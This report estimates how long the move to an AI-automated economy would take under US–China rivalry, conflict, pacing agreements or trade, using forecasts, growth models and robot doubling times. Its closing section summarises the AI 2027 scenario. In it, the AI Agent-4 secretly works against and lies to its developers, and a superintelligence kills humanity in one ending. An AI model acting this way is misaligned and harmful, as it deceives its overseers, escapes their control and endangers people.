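# How long the transition to advanced AI would take under international cooperation and under conflict

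## What is being timed, and what counts as cooperation or conflict

The transition to advanced AI is the change from an economy that runs on human labour to one in which AI systems and robots do most of the work. Forecasters disagree about how many years it will take, partly for technical reasons and partly for political ones. The United States and China have the leading AI developers, and actions the two governments take against each other, or agreements they make, could either speed up the transition or delay it.

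Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, show how much timelines can differ. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines an American company racing a Chinese rival. In that scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act together to hold AI back, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

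*AI 2040* gives 2030 as the date for a world without a deal, so the deal adds ten years, not the thirteen between the 2027 and 2040 dates. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as something governments should do, without claiming that they will. The 2027 date was closer to a forecast. Lifland, one of the writers, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the timing was similar to the lead author's median when the team began to write. A forecaster's median is the date they think equally likely to prove too early or too late.

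Neither date marks when the economy becomes automated, either. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote from *AI 2040* in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, despite severe negotiated limits on AI progress and robot production. In that scenario, this growth happens while superintelligence is still years away.

### The end point and its markers

A highly automated economy is one in which AI systems and robots do most of the work that people now do for pay. Statisticians could identify one by the share of working-age people in paid work, the share of today's tasks that machines perform, or the growth rate of output. The same economy could qualify by one of these measures and not by another.

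Suppose that AI takes over half of today's tasks, counted by hours, at negligible cost, and that the economy needs every task in fixed proportion. The people who did the automated half move to the other half. Twice as many people now work on each remaining task, so output doubles. If the shift takes ten years, output grows by about 7% a year. This economy is at the threshold of high automation by task share, yet everyone still has a job. Its growth is well above recent rates, but far below the roughly 70% a year that 200-fold growth in a decade implies.

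The share of tasks that AI can do and the demand for people can rise together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Over much of the same year, the working time that its staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77%, partly through new hires. This is one firm and an unusual kind of work, so it shows only that such a combination is possible.

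Another weakness of employment as a marker is that it may never fall to zero. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, reports Kokotajlo's view that jobs with legal protection, such as a judge's, or jobs where people prefer a human, such as a carer's, could survive even when machines can do them. He expects a wave of mass unemployment to begin between 2028 and 2030. Years could pass between the start of that wave and the point when most people are out of work.

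Even when forecasters agree on a marker and its trend, the date depends on the threshold they choose. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and extrapolated it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. At that growth rate, revenue would reach $1 trillion in the autumn of 2028 and $10 trillion in the spring of 2030. The AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows which figure would correspond to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI also has many definitions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the term for AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

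The task share best fits the definition of a highly automated economy, because the definition is about who does the work. But national statistics track jobs and output far more closely than tasks.

### Capability time and adoption time

The wait for a highly automated economy has two parts:

> today → *capability time* → AI systems can do nearly all the work → *adoption time* → AI systems and robots do most of it

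Capability time is the number of years until AI systems can do nearly all the work in question, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Adoption time is the number of further years until those systems, with the robots, power and factories they need, do that work across the economy. Rendall and colleagues report that sceptics expect a long adoption time because even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production and be put into practice.

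Firms start adopting AI before capability time ends, so adoption time covers only the adoption that remains once the technology is ready. It could be long if AI research advances much faster than everything else, and short if capability improves gradually over decades while businesses keep pace. It could even be zero, because capability time runs until machines can do *nearly all* of the work, and the end point requires only that they do *most* of it.

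What AI "can do" also depends on how it is measured. Many forecasts rest on benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with computer-checkable answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from records of actual work inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks than those forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, benchmark-based dates put the end of capability time too early. His evidence includes little or nothing from Anthropic, the developer behind the most striking recent claims of acceleration, so it does not establish whether the same is true there.

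### Four pathways

A race is rivalry in which each side speeds up its own programme without damaging the other's. In open conflict, states damage each other's capacity through embargoes, sabotage or war. A pacing agreement is an international agreement that limits how fast AI capabilities may rise and includes checks on compliance. These checks are largely meant to catch covert projects, which are AI programmes that a party hides from the others. States can also cooperate without limiting the pace of AI development, by trading chips and robots and sharing safety research.

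Governments affect capability time mostly through effective compute, the quantity of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Analysts often count the hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. An embargo cuts a rival's supply of this hardware, while a pacing agreement might cap the supply for all parties.

The pathways can overlap. *AI 2027*, the best-known story of a race, also includes open conflict, since American export controls on chips help hold China to about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Theft is harder to classify. A state that copies a rival's model gains speed without damaging the rival's programme, so theft belongs with racing, although the victim might well respond with open conflict.

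The present does not fit neatly into one pathway either. Rendall and colleagues describe an American narrative of a race already under way, but judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A race also depends on the lead, which is how many months the most advanced developer or country is ahead of the next. In an August 2026 review of its scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months on a combined benchmark score, and found no sign of the all-out Chinese effort that the scenario had set in mid-2026.

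The table shows which way each pathway could move the two times relative to the default timeline, the dates a forecaster expects if no government acts to change the pace.

| Pathway | Capability time | Adoption time |
|---|---|---|
| Race | − | ± |
| Open conflict | + | + |
| Pacing agreement | + | ± |
| Trade and safety cooperation without limits on pace | ± | − |

*− shorter; + longer; ± could go either way*

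A single sign shows the effect of the more obvious mechanism, but the actual effect may differ. Racing states put more money and chips into AI research, which shortens capability time. They may also push their industries to automate, or they may divert chips from those industries to research. Embargoes and war break the supply chains that both research and robot factories need. A country at war may still automate faster where soldiers have left jobs empty, so the plus under adoption is the less certain of the two.

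The effect of an embargo on the timeline also depends on which country it slows. If it slows only the country in second place, the date when the first country reaches advanced AI may not change.

A pacing agreement lengthens capability time by design. Its effect on adoption depends on what it limits. Limits on robots, as in *AI 2040*, would slow adoption, while limits on AI research alone would give the rest of the economy years to catch up. Open trade shortens adoption time by making robots and their parts cheaper everywhere. It also gives developers more chips and customers, though shared safety standards or less fear of a rival could lead them to take longer.

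### Current default timelines

The AI Futures Project publishes the most closely watched of the short forecasts. Its basic milestone is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028. Lifland's was mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (AI Productivity, 2026). The AI Futures Project reported that by August the forecasts were slightly shorter and Halstead gave the milestone a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030.

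In November the group revised its forecast again, by much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), such a system must handle all of a frontier project's coding and match a top research team's judgement about what to study and how to read the results. This could set off an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gives a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028.

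Their main reason was a report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they used to, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the current acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

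*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports far later dates. It surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must be on sale commercially and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

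| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | unclear whether it allowed for deliberate slowdowns |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
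| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI on commercial sale | 2050 (experts' median), 2047 (superforecasters' median) | most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |

### Why the dates do not line up

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts are for different events, so the 23 years between them don't measure how far optimists and pessimists disagree about a single event. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to be good at one job inside one company, at whatever price the company will pay, while the institute's AGI has to be good at every desk job and affordable to ordinary buyers.

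How long it takes to get from one to the other is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that people with long timelines usually expect a bottleneck at that step, for instance in collecting data from fields outside AI research. METR's report covers the automation of AI research and has no evidence about that later step, so someone could accept every number in it and still forecast 2050. The November forecast therefore does not seem to refute the slower ones.

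The dates also rest on different conditions. Each is a conditional forecast, an estimate that assumes some other event happens. The AI Futures Project now assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This excludes voluntary pauses by companies as well as government action, so it is a little stricter than a default timeline. The institute's published question sets no such condition, so its panellists could allow for regulation or war. Measuring how much time an agreement would add requires a starting date that does not already include the chance of one.

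The institute's date of 2050 is conditional, which makes it earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it happens at all. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The panel's 75% mark, on the same condition, is 2065, which puts the unconditional even-odds year somewhere in the later 2050s. The panel answered about six months before METR's report, and some members may have changed their minds since.

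Matching dates can mislead just as easily. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. The superforecasters gave the same year three years later, but for a different milestone. Some forecasts lack a usable definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in January 2025 AI company leaders gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, and it marks their definition as unclear.

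Every milestone in the table concerns coding, research or other work that a person could do at a desk. The forecasts do not cover how long AI would take to become capable of the work done on building sites and farms or in kitchens and hospital wards, and none of them includes the time needed to adopt AI for any kind of work.

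## From capable AI to an automated economy

Firms take time to automate a job after AI becomes able to do it. A company that wants AI to keep its accounts has to connect the software to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and change the work of everyone who deals with the accounts department. Automating work on a building site or in a hospital ward also requires robots, which need factories and chips to build them and electricity to run them. Law and custom add delays too, sometimes even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

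Automating the economy would take time even if no government raced, imposed an embargo or signed an agreement, and economists disagree widely about how much. In one model that leaves out nearly all of the delays, output eventually grows by 18% a year. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to assume very capable AI by 2030, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% a year.

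### Automation without delays

The 18% comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, in which Korinek and Suh (2024) define AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into very small tasks. Teaching an economics class, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. They then rank the tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computing a machine needs. Walking over uneven ground is easy for people, but it takes a machine far more computing than adding up a spreadsheet.

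People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain threshold of complexity. This threshold rises exponentially as AI improves, and firms automate each task as soon as machines can do it, provided that is cheaper. If complexity has an upper limit, as the finite computing capacity of the human brain suggests, the threshold eventually passes the hardest task and automation is complete. Otherwise, some tasks always remain for people.

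The economy needs all the tasks together, and extra work on one makes up only poorly for too little work on another. As the threshold rises, firms spread their machines over more tasks and their workers over fewer. People earn more than machines as long as there is less labour in each remaining human task than there is capital in each automated one. That ends when the automated share of tasks reaches

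> (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

where K is the stock of capital and L the amount of labour, in units that do equal work in a task open to both. With equal amounts of the two, the critical share is 50%. With ten times as much capital as labour, it is about 91%. Beyond it, a person earns only what a machine would earn for the same work.

Wages can fall well before that point. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, and tasks that are especially poor substitutes for one another, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards drop by about 85%. Building more machines supports wages and raises the share of tasks that can be automated before wages fall, so the outcome for workers depends on whether investment keeps up with automation.

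Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Assumed path of automation | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | about 2% a year | keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | 18% a year in the long run | rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | 18% a year in the long run, with an earlier take-off | collapse after about 3 years |
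| Bout of automation | many tasks quickly, with an endless tail of hard ones | slower once the bout is over | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Korinek and Suh took their assumed timelines of 20 and 5 years from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. The scenarios are therefore not evidence of when full automation will come.

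The 18% depends on assumptions too, though less visibly. Once machines can do everything, long-run growth equals the yearly output of a unit of capital, minus depreciation and a discount for impatience, divided by a measure of people's reluctance to put off consumption:

> (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.18

The 0.5 means that a unit of capital produces half its value every year. If it produced 0.3 of its value, growth would be 8%. The formula does not include the number of years until full automation.

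The wage collapse, by contrast, is a result of the model. If complexity has an upper limit, wages collapse however much people save. With the published parameters, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 in the model's units to 0.5. The early timing also follows from the model. Machines do 61% of tasks at the start, and the starting stock of capital puts the critical share at 82%. If automation rises linearly to 100% in five years, it passes 82% after 2.7 years, close to the three years in the simulation.

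This model has no adoption time. Machines take over half of the tasks that people do at the start by year 10 of the baseline AGI scenario, and by the middle of year 3 of the aggressive one. Measured by share of tasks, the economy is therefore highly automated before AI can do the hardest ones. Machines can take over tasks without delay only because capital in the model can turn into whatever machine a newly automated task requires. In practice, existing capital such as office buildings cannot turn into robots, so someone has to build them.

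### How fast machines could multiply

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that robots could end up doing most of the building. In the past, factories needed workers, so adding more machines eventually did little to raise output. If human-level AI and dextrous robots could replace nearly all skilled labour, machines could extract materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build the factories, power plants and chips those robots need. The industrial base could then double many times without running short of workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion.

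Automating the economy requires far better robots than exist today. They compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in everyday settings to that of an extremely drunk person, although a surgical robot under human control can peel a quail egg without breaking the membrane inside. They see the main obstacles as cost and teaching robots to move as flexibly as people do. They expect high demand for humanoid robots at first, because most equipment is made for human workers, followed by more specialised machines.

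The length of an industrial explosion depends on how long the stock of machines takes to double and how large it is at the start. Growing from 1% of the needed stock to all of it is a 100-fold increase, which takes about 6.6 doublings.

| Share of needed stock at the start | Doublings | Years if the stock doubles every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
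| 1% | 6.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Growing from 1% of the final stock of machines to half of it takes about 5.6 doublings. Machines could therefore be doing most of the work after 2.8, 5.6 or 11.3 years if the stock doubles every six months, every year or every two years, respectively. The starting share matters as much as the pace, because starting with a tenth as many machines adds 3.3 doublings.

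The doubling times in the table are illustrations. Published growth rates help show which are plausible, though most cover something broader than robots. In the long run of Korinek and Suh's model, the whole capital stock grows by 18% a year and doubles in just under four years. At that rate, going from 1% to full coverage would take about 26 years. But this capital includes every kind of building and machine, and a new industry can grow much faster than the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario assumes that the computing available to run AI doubles every year, while the growth in *AI 2040* would require world output to double about every 16 months. A six-month doubling time for robots and factories would be faster than any of these.

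Construction times make such speeds even harder to reach. If a factory takes two years to build and the stock of machines is to double every six months, the stock will grow 16-fold during construction, so builders would have to start work today on factories for an economy 16 times as large. Robots could shorten construction, but the doubling time would still depend on whichever essential part takes longest to build, which might be a power plant or a chip factory rather than the robots.

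The doubling time could also change. Car makers could convert existing plants to build robots, which would make the first doublings quick, while shortages of materials could slow the last ones. Better technology would counteract this slowdown by shortening doubling times. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not if nobody agrees to slow down.

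### Weak links

The main economic argument for a slower transition is that an economy can grow only as fast as its least productive essential parts, which Jones (2026) calls weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer today gives its user about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but that user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI could well lift American growth above the roughly 2% a year of the past 150 years, but the large gains would come late because firms would first have to automate the vast majority of weak links.

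Korinek and Suh's equations imply that nearly all of the possible gain in output comes from the last tenth of tasks to be automated. If machines are unlimited, only the tasks still done by humans hold output back. With the substitutability between tasks used in their simulations, automating a share *s* of tasks can then multiply output by at most 1/(1 − *s*)², compared with an economy without automation. The maximum is fourfold at 50% automation, 100-fold at 90% and 10,000-fold at 99%.

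Economists disagree about research over the same issue. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort, and in their conservative scenario AI supplies a 10-million-fold increase. Because research also needs laboratories and physical experiments, they use a formula that gives thinking a weight of 70% and lets it make up for missing lab work. With the labs unchanged, a 10,000-fold increase in thinking raises total research effort about 630-fold. If thinking and lab work were as hard to substitute for each other as tasks are in Korinek and Suh's simulations, the same increase would raise total effort only 3.3-fold.

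MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while others waited for experiments. They add that AI could put enormous effort into choosing the most useful experiments, reuse old data and run simulations, and that investors would have strong reasons to build more labs. These are good reasons to expect more than a 3.3-fold increase, but the last relies on construction, which is part of the delay in question.

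In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) find that faster research has little effect in the near term. In their model, research still depends on physical tasks, and the faster research due to AI raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030. They think this is probably a lower bound, because the model omits some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. The model also ends in 2030, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the decade after AI matches human researchers, so both accounts could be right.

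The study, which the AI developer Anthropic published through its own institute, gives three scenarios without probabilities. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is then growing by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other jobs, such as construction, are 34% higher. The model's inputs include how widely firms use AI, so these figures do not show how fast firms would adopt it.

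Even with 15% growth, this economy is not highly automated. People still do more than half of the cognitive work and, since the model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, nearly all of the physical work. Physical work is now the bottleneck and pays more than cognitive work, which would give firms a strong reason to automate it next.

### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists about the effects of capable AI on the economy. Their survey is separate from the one that produced the 2050 date for AGI. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

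The respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can assist in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI matches the cost and reliability of people today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

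The scenarios describe what AI can do but not how much firms use it, so the respondents' forecasts for the rapid scenario are close to direct estimates of adoption. The table gives the median forecasts. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in 2025.

| Group | GDP growth, 2045–49 | Same, in the rapid scenario | Labour force participation, 2050 | Same, in the rapid scenario |
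|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The median economist expects more than half of American adults to still be in the labour force twenty years after AI surpasses people at most tasks. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline in participation to AI, or about 10 million jobs, and the rest mainly to an ageing population and other trends. If adoption is measured by employment, this forecast implies that it would take well over 20 years. AI experts forecast almost the same participation rate.

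Adoption could be further along if measured by tasks. Economists expect a large shift between kinds of work. In the rapid scenario, care and service jobs grow to 57% of the labour force by 2050, and skilled trade and industrial jobs shrink to 8%.

The most common reason economists in the survey gave for slow growth was slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity measurably. Some also cited the years needed to build power plants, data centres and robot factories, and the time businesses need to integrate new tools, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

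History is a reasonable but imperfect guide here. When factories adopted electric motors, engineers had to work out the new designs themselves. AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks could do much of the planning for its own adoption. Adoption would still have to wait for permits, construction and customers, so the lag between capable AI and an automated economy might shrink without disappearing.

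The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. For growth in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario, the economists' median 10th-percentile forecast was 1.0% and their median 90th-percentile forecast was 7.0%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts, about 14% of the probability fell on participation below 45%. Some AI experts expected growth well above 10%. The sample may not be typical, since only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and region, which made little difference, but they could not correct for economists with strong views about AI being more willing to spend eight hours on the survey.

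They also found that most of the disagreement among experts about the long-run economy came from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how fast AI would advance. If that is right, better forecasts of capability time would still leave much of the disagreement about dates unresolved.

### When computing power limits the number of AI workers

A simulation from the research organisation RAND gives results between the economists' median and Korinek and Suh's 18%. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two extreme worlds from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI helps human workers and researchers but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can create more agents by buying more computing hardware. Sytsma leaves out transition costs and assumes the agents are safe.

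The supply of agents in Agent World is still limited by how much of its output the economy spends on computing, what the hardware costs and how many agents a given amount of hardware can run. Nobody knows these values, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, varying computing investment from 0.3% to 10% of GDP and the number of agents per unit of hardware across a thousandfold range.

| | No-AI baseline | Tool World | Agent World |
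|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |

Sytsma reports that by 2045 the Agent World economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy, but a small number of runs with explosive growth raise that average. The difference in a typical run is closer to what 20 years of growth at 4.6% instead of 2.0% a year would produce, which is an economy only about 1.7 times as large. In about 2% of runs, Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World because its agents are few and inefficient.

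The number of agents per unit of hardware affects the gap between the two worlds most, followed by investment in computing and the agents' skill at research. Partial automation of research adds little. The growth advantage is marginal when agents make up 10–50% of the research workforce, but it exceeds 15 percentage points by 2045 when they make up more than 90%. This fits Jones's argument about weak links, but in Sytsma's account the reason is that ideas become harder to find and only a huge number of researchers can compensate.

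Agent World is meant to be an upper bound on the gains, yet its median growth is about a quarter of Korinek and Suh's long-run rate. One reason is that Korinek and Suh's 18% applies once automation is complete, while Sytsma's averages include the early years, when agents are scarce. The simulation has no explicit limit on energy, and it counts robots as part of the agents without modelling the factories that make them. Adding those limits would lengthen the transition.

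### Trade in chips, minerals and machinery

Besides making hardware cheaper, trade can save construction time. If one country is good at making chips and another at making motors and batteries, trade spares each the years it would need to build the industry it lacks. Without trade, the missing industry would limit the rest of each country's production.

Korinek and Suh expect chips and the equipment for making them to be bottlenecks in the short term, until industry has built enough of both. Sytsma assumes the price of computing falls by 15% a year until it reaches a floor. At that rate, a trade barrier that raised the price by 25% would cancel about 16 months of decline, and removing one would gain the same amount of time. The delay to full automation could be shorter or longer because it also depends on everything else the economy needs.

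Minerals are different because nobody can manufacture more of them. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh give a fixed resource 10% of the economy's income. Growth eventually stops, and wages peak after about ten years even with business-as-usual automation. Trade can only move the existing minerals to the factories that need them. In this version of the model, a country that lost half of its supply would produce about 7% less with the same workers and machines. That estimate may be far too low for chips and robots because, in the formula, other inputs can replace the missing mineral, whereas a factory that lacks one irreplaceable material may have to stop.

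Neither Korinek and Suh nor Sytsma includes a separate term for trade in these equations. Sytsma treats supply-chain limits as already included in the wide ranges of his inputs. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey named trade wars as a factor slowing growth, but the reported forecasts do not isolate that effect. None of this work therefore estimates how many years open trade would save.

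Starting from 1% of the needed machines, full coverage takes about 6.6 doublings, so every month that trade takes off the doubling time brings it forward by 6.6 months. If cheaper parts and machine tools cut the doubling time from 24 months to 18, full coverage would take 10 years instead of 13.3. Trade would save much less time if the main delay were in permits or in reorganising offices, since imported machinery does little to speed up either.

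## How a race shortens the time to advanced AI

Governments in a race could bring advanced AI forward by paying for more chips and power stations, approving construction faster, requiring fewer tests, using AI for AI research sooner and directing factories to make robots. Companies competing for customers would do much of this anyway. A race may have a bigger effect by making the leading developer afraid to slow down, even when it has good reason to.

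### Where the time could be saved

A single large purchase of computing hardware saves little time, because hardware and algorithms already improve so fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that algorithmic efficiency grows, in most cases, between 3-fold and 10-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow between 10-fold and 33-fold a year, and doubling a developer's hardware once would save about two and a half to three and a half months. The extra chips would also allow more experiments, which might save a little more. To save years, governments would have to keep hardware growing faster than it does now, which would require new chip factories and power stations.

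Faster permits speed up a project only when the permit is the last thing the builder is waiting for. If a data centre's approval takes a year and its power supply takes two, and both can proceed at once, waiving the approval saves no time.

Skipping safety tests mostly shortens adoption time. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that developers often release a model a few months after getting internal results, and that testers spend only part of that time looking for dangerous behaviour. Without those tests, customers would get the model sooner, but the developer's own researchers can already use it before release. Capability time shortens only if the developer also skips checks that would have delayed its own use of the model or the training of the next one.

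A government can concentrate resources that a market would spread among competitors. In *AI 2027*, the American government considers taking data centres from trailing companies, which would raise the leader's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. At the growth rates above, this 2.5-fold increase would save roughly three to five months. The Chinese government in the story merges its companies' research and sends over 80% of new chips to one site. This helps China keep up with the leader but does not directly make the leader reach advanced AI sooner.

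Each of these savings is a few months at most. A race could save years only by using AI to do AI research, where each gain can help produce the next.

### The race ending

The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. It uses a progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up research. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

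| Date | OpenBrain's best AI | Progress multiplier | China's distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Agent-1, a research assistant | 1.5 | about 6 months |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at running experiments | 3 | – |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 | – |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, further improved | 25 (China: 10) | 2 months |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 | 2 months |
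| November 2027 | Agent-5, far beyond any human at AI research | – | 3 months |

The multiplier covers only algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress, so the fourfold speed-up in March roughly doubles the overall pace. The multiplier also grows much more slowly than the AI workforce. By March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. By September, the main constraint is computing power for experiments.

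A high multiplier also cannot last indefinitely. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a field that would reach physical limits after another five to ten years of human research. With a multiplier of 100, it would reach those limits in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then stop.

China narrows the gap by stealing Agent-2 in February 2027. In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo in October, and a new committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The main argument for continuing is that DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-5 follows in November. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because his side is winning.

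The race slows adoption at first because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own research. It releases a cheaper model only in July 2027, when its American competitors start to catch up. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point.

Adoption speeds up in 2028, when both governments create special economic zones to build up their militaries. AI plans the factories there, officials waive the usual permits, and displaced workers follow instructions from their phones and glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month. People realise they are obsolete in late 2029, about two years after superintelligence arrives, and the AI kills them in mid-2030.

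### Wartime factories as a precedent

Kokotajlo and colleagues base their estimate of the pace of robot production on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft and tanks. They guess that a million superintelligent AIs could manage a similar conversion about five times faster, so one that took two years at the wartime pace would take about five months. American plants build about a million cars a month, and they assume that converting a tenth of those plants might yield 100,000 robots a month.

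The war shows that a government can redirect existing factories quickly, but the factor of five is a guess about AI. Better planning would prevent many mistakes and idle hours. It would do less to shorten the time machine tools take to build and ship, and equipment is the bottleneck in the scenario.

At a constant rate of a million robots a month, building 100 million would still take more than eight years. If output doubled every year, it would take less than three, so the date depends mostly on continued growth. The scenario assumes that the zones would double in size in about a year on their own, and faster while they can buy from the rest of the economy. Part of the argument is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. That comparison leaves out the mines, steelworks and chip factories that supply the car factory, which a growing robot economy would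 eventually have to copy too.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, although there is no agreement with China. OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, shuts it down once researchers prove that it has lied, and trains Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Agent-4 had reached a multiplier of 70, while Safer-1 barely reaches 20. By December 2027, OpenBrain has lost its lead.

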